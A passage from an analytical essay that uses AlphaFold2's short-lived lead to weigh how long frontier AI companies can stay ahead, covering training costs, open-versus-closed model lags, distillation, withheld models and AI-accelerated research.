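This is a reasonable argument as long as other AI breakthroughs resemble AlphaFold2. There are at least four reasons to doubt that they will.

### DeepMind chose to publish

A company determined to keep its lead would not have given the talk, let alone published the paper and the weights. Mohammed AlQuraishi estimated that academics would have needed at least five or six years on their own, which may be a better guide to how long a secretive company's lead would last than the lags that actually occurred. Isomorphic Labs' unpublished system, still unmatched after ten months, also suggests that secrecy can prolong a lead.

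The usual reply is that secrets leak even when nobody publishes them, because employees change jobs and rivals can study any product a company sells. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis, in *Are open models catching up*, divides the history of large language models into early scaling, reasoning and agentic eras. At the start of each era, one leading laboratory jumped ahead. Others then worked out what it had done, reproduced it and closed the gap. "Nothing stays secret forever," the firm writes. The AlphaFold series followed much the same cycle, as trRosetta caught up with the first AlphaFold and RoseTTAFold2 caught up with the second.

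However, this reply works only if there is a product to study. DeepMind had to enter AlphaFold2 in a public contest to show how good it was, but a company whose AI was good at AI research could benefit from using it privately. So the objection mostly succeeds. The AlphaFold2 lags show how long a lead lasts after the leader has revealed a result and some of the method, but they are little evidence about a breakthrough that stays inside the company.

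### AlphaFold2 was cheap to train

OpenFold's main training run would have cost about $100,000 at the price assumed earlier. Frontier language models need far more computing. An A100 GPU can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second in the number format commonly used for training, so OpenFold's run used no more than:

50,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 5.6 × 10²² operations

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than a thousand times as many. Epoch labels that figure speculative, but even if it is far off, a university laboratory could not train a model of that size. Many companies also struggle to match this scale of computing. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

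But followers can manage with less. The table uses Epoch's estimates to compare GPT-5 with Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Released | Training operations | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

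Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5, a difference well within the margin of error, in less than six months and with about an eleventh of the computing. These figures leave out the experiments that each company ran before training, and a follower can skip many of those because the leader has already found out what works. Costs also keep falling. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* notes an August 2025 Epoch estimate that models small enough for a consumer GPU match the frontier within about a year.

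High costs probably lengthen leads somewhat, because they limit the possible followers to well-funded companies rather than every good laboratory. But several companies can still afford to follow.

Cost could protect a leader better in hardware than in software. A rival to TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, has to build factories as well as learn the method, whereas anyone with AlphaFold2's weights could copy it for free. Yudkowsky cited TSMC as a company that had stayed ahead even though its rivals were also investing billions. Christiano predicted in 2021 that Nvidia's lead in GPUs would erode, but he admitted that he had lost the same bet over the previous year, when Nvidia's shares rose 70% and the shares he had bought in other chip companies rose 50%.

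### The leader kept moving

A group that matches a leader's older system may still be behind the leader's current work. When RoseTTAFold2 matched AlphaFold2, DeepMind was less than a year from publishing AlphaFold3. ByteDance released Protenix-v1, the first open model to come close to AlphaFold3 on antibodies, in the same month that Isomorphic announced AlphaFold3's successor.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, distinguishes two gaps that people often confuse. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. In May 2023 Baker's laboratory was 30 months behind on the backward-looking measure, because it had just reached the accuracy that DeepMind showed in December 2020. Nobody could know the forward-looking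 gap, which depended on what DeepMind had built since then and how hard it would be to copy. Most published estimates are backward-looking because they can be calculated from past results.

A leader can stay a year ahead without increasing its lead. Lambert (2026) observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that every four to six months, a new open model prompts discussion of how close open models have come to the best closed ones. The followers have changed from Meta, with its Llama models, to a group of Chinese companies, which are still trying to catch up. Christiano could accept a world like this, where the leader always stays ahead but the followers remain close.

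A constant gap in months is reassuring only if the pace of progress is also fairly constant, because the same number of months covers more progress when the pace increases.

### A short lead may be enough

AlphaFold2 sped up biology, but it did not help DeepMind much with inventing the next neural network. Its predicted structures did speed up AI development by serving as training data, but rivals benefited from them too. An AI that could do AI research would be different, because its owner could use it to extend the lead.

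Suppose a developer uses a new system to speed up its own research and doesn't share the system, while its nearest rivals are seven months behind at normal research speed. The table shows how far ahead the developer would be, in months of normal-speed research, when the rivals had the same system. The figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast.

| Leader's research speed | Rivals work at normal speed | Rivals work at half the leader's speed |
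|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7 months | – |
| 5 times normal | 35 months | 14 months |
| 20 times normal | 140 months | 14 months |

If research runs at five times normal speed, a seven-month lead equals almost three years of research at the normal pace. At 20 times, it equals more than eleven years, about twice as long as AlQuraishi thought academics would need to match AlphaFold2 unaided. These speeds are for the whole research process, including waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, so an AI that writes code 20 times as fast does not make research 20 times as fast. The calculation also assumes that discoveries don't get harder as the easy ones run out.

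In the last column, rivals also have research tools that speed them up, but these are weaker and give them only half the leader's speed. They still finish their seven months of work much sooner than they would without the tools. If the leader works at five times normal speed, rivals work at 2.5 times and need 2.8 months, during which the leader does 14 months' worth of research. The leader also does 14 months' worth if it works at 20 times normal speed, because the amount depends only on how much faster it is than its rivals.

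This is close to the central disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at AI research to come years before AI that is excellent at it. Many companies would use the mediocre kind, so rivals would be speeding up too. Yudkowsky thinks a small difference in ability could produce an enormous difference in results, and compares it to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron in a reactor leads on average to 0.999 new ones, a thousand neutrons dwindle to about 368 after a thousand generations and to practically none after ten thousand. If each leads to 1.001, the thousand become about 2,700 and then 22 million. A developer just past such a threshold could leave behind a rival only slightly short of it.

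Even Christiano's gradual picture leaves room for a decisive lead late in the process. He sketched a rough sequence in which AI output doubles about once a year until AI takes over the research, after which the doublings take six months, then three, and so on. A seven-month lead at the moment of takeover is worth one doubling and part of the next. Six months later, the same lead is worth far more, because all the remaining doublings fit into less than seven months:

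3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 months

In reality, something such as a chip shortage would interrupt the series. But a lag that hardly matters one year could be overwhelming the next. The protein case can't settle this, because no version of AlphaFold set off such a process. Of the four objections, this one weakens the optimistic argument most.

### How far open models trail closed ones

General AI models offer more direct evidence about current leads. Researchers usually compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Epoch AI has published several estimates of the gap. *How far behind are open models?* and *How far behind is open-source AI?* are two independent analyses. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has compared models' hacking abilities, and The Decoder reports its figures in *Open-weight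 models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Many benchmarks combined | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 (6 by a stricter test) |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | June 2026 | Another combined index | 2 to 3.5 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
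| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The most generous tests give the shortest lags. For its May estimate, Epoch took the best open model available on each day and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. An open model passed if it scored higher in as few as 5% of resampled results. For example, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The margins of error overlap, so a generous test may count the two as level, but under a strict test Kimi K2.6 would still be behind. Epoch's average lag rises to six months when the open model must score higher.

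Private benchmarks probably measure the gap better, because developers can tune a model to do well on public ones. Epoch suspects that the makers of open models do this more aggressively. If so, open models in 2026 were closer to eight months behind than four.

The trend is even less clear. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the gap peaked at almost ten months only a few weeks before that and has shrunk since. One important release can change the gap by months, so both could be right about their own measures, and a trend drawn from a few such points may be unreliable.

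Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). This does not contradict Amodei's estimate, because general benchmarks do not test the hacking abilities he was talking about. In October, Epoch estimated that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model and the best open model at hacking, was six to seven months behind, at the lower end of Amodei's range.

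A lead can also be useful without being decisive. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model equally good at attacking them. It estimates that this time has fallen from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. A model half a year behind can still do harm. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

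One company's lead over its closest rival, which none of these figures measures, is usually smaller. On Epoch's index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored within half a point of each other, and all three came out between 19 February and 16 April 2026. No public system had a margin close to AlphaFold2's at CASP14.

### Distillation and withheld models

Rivals can shorten the lag by sending a leading model large numbers of prompts and training their own model to imitate its answers. Google has long complained about this, and one actor allegedly sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to extract its reasoning, according to Fast Company Middle East. Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT, told the magazine that "the moat is shrinking", meaning that the leaders have less protection against competitors.

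DeepMind let outsiders train on AlphaFold2's predictions but does not allow them to train rival models on AlphaFold3's. A company that sells a chatbot has a harder time keeping rivals from training on its outputs, because it has to answer every customer and a rival's prompts may look like anyone else's.

It is hard to tell how much of the catching up was due to distillation. In the protein case, RoseTTAFold came close without it, and OpenFold probably gained only a little accuracy from it. Distillation may matter more for language models, since their answers can reveal methods of reasoning that are hard to learn from ordinary text. But distillation alone mostly teaches a follower what the leader's released model can already do, so it is more useful for catching up than for overtaking.

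It also requires access, which a leader can refuse. Epoch warns that its figures may understate the true gap because companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. In April 2026, that model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen in its tests.

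If a company uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, and rivals match it six months after release, its lead was nine months. AlphaFold2's lead should likewise be counted from when DeepMind had a working system. RoseTTAFold's preprint appeared about a year after that point, and six and a half months after AlphaFold2's results became public.

### How far the analogy goes

The protein case is a fair guide to what happens after a leader shows a striking result and explains roughly how it got there. Strong followers stop wasting effort on approaches that don't work, and they need less computing than the leader did. In both protein prediction and language modeling, followers also seem to catch up on familiar tests before harder ones. Open models approached AlphaFold3 on ligands long before they did on antibodies, and open language models look several months closer to the frontier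 on public benchmarks than on private ones. Early claims to have matched the leader therefore deserve some suspicion.

In both cases, a lead is also worth less commercially when most customers don't need the best system. RoseTTAFold was good enough for biologists to use while they waited for AlphaFold2. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper AI models, which can cost up to 50 times less, are good enough for many routine tasks.

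The analogy is weaker in other ways. The groups that followed DeepMind could all use public data and public blind tests, whereas AI companies have private data and disagree about which benchmarks matter. Their models also cost far more to train than AlphaFold2 did. These differences should make AI companies' leads last longer than DeepMind's did.

Competition works in the opposite direction. Few groups had the resources to challenge DeepMind in 2020, and they had less reason to try once it had made AlphaFold2 freely available. In general AI, several companies are spending billions to overtake each other, and none can expect the winner to release its weights. Christiano's view implies that such rivalry makes jumps as large as AlphaFold2's less likely. The close scores of early 2026 are consistent with that, but they don't cover models that companies were using only internally.
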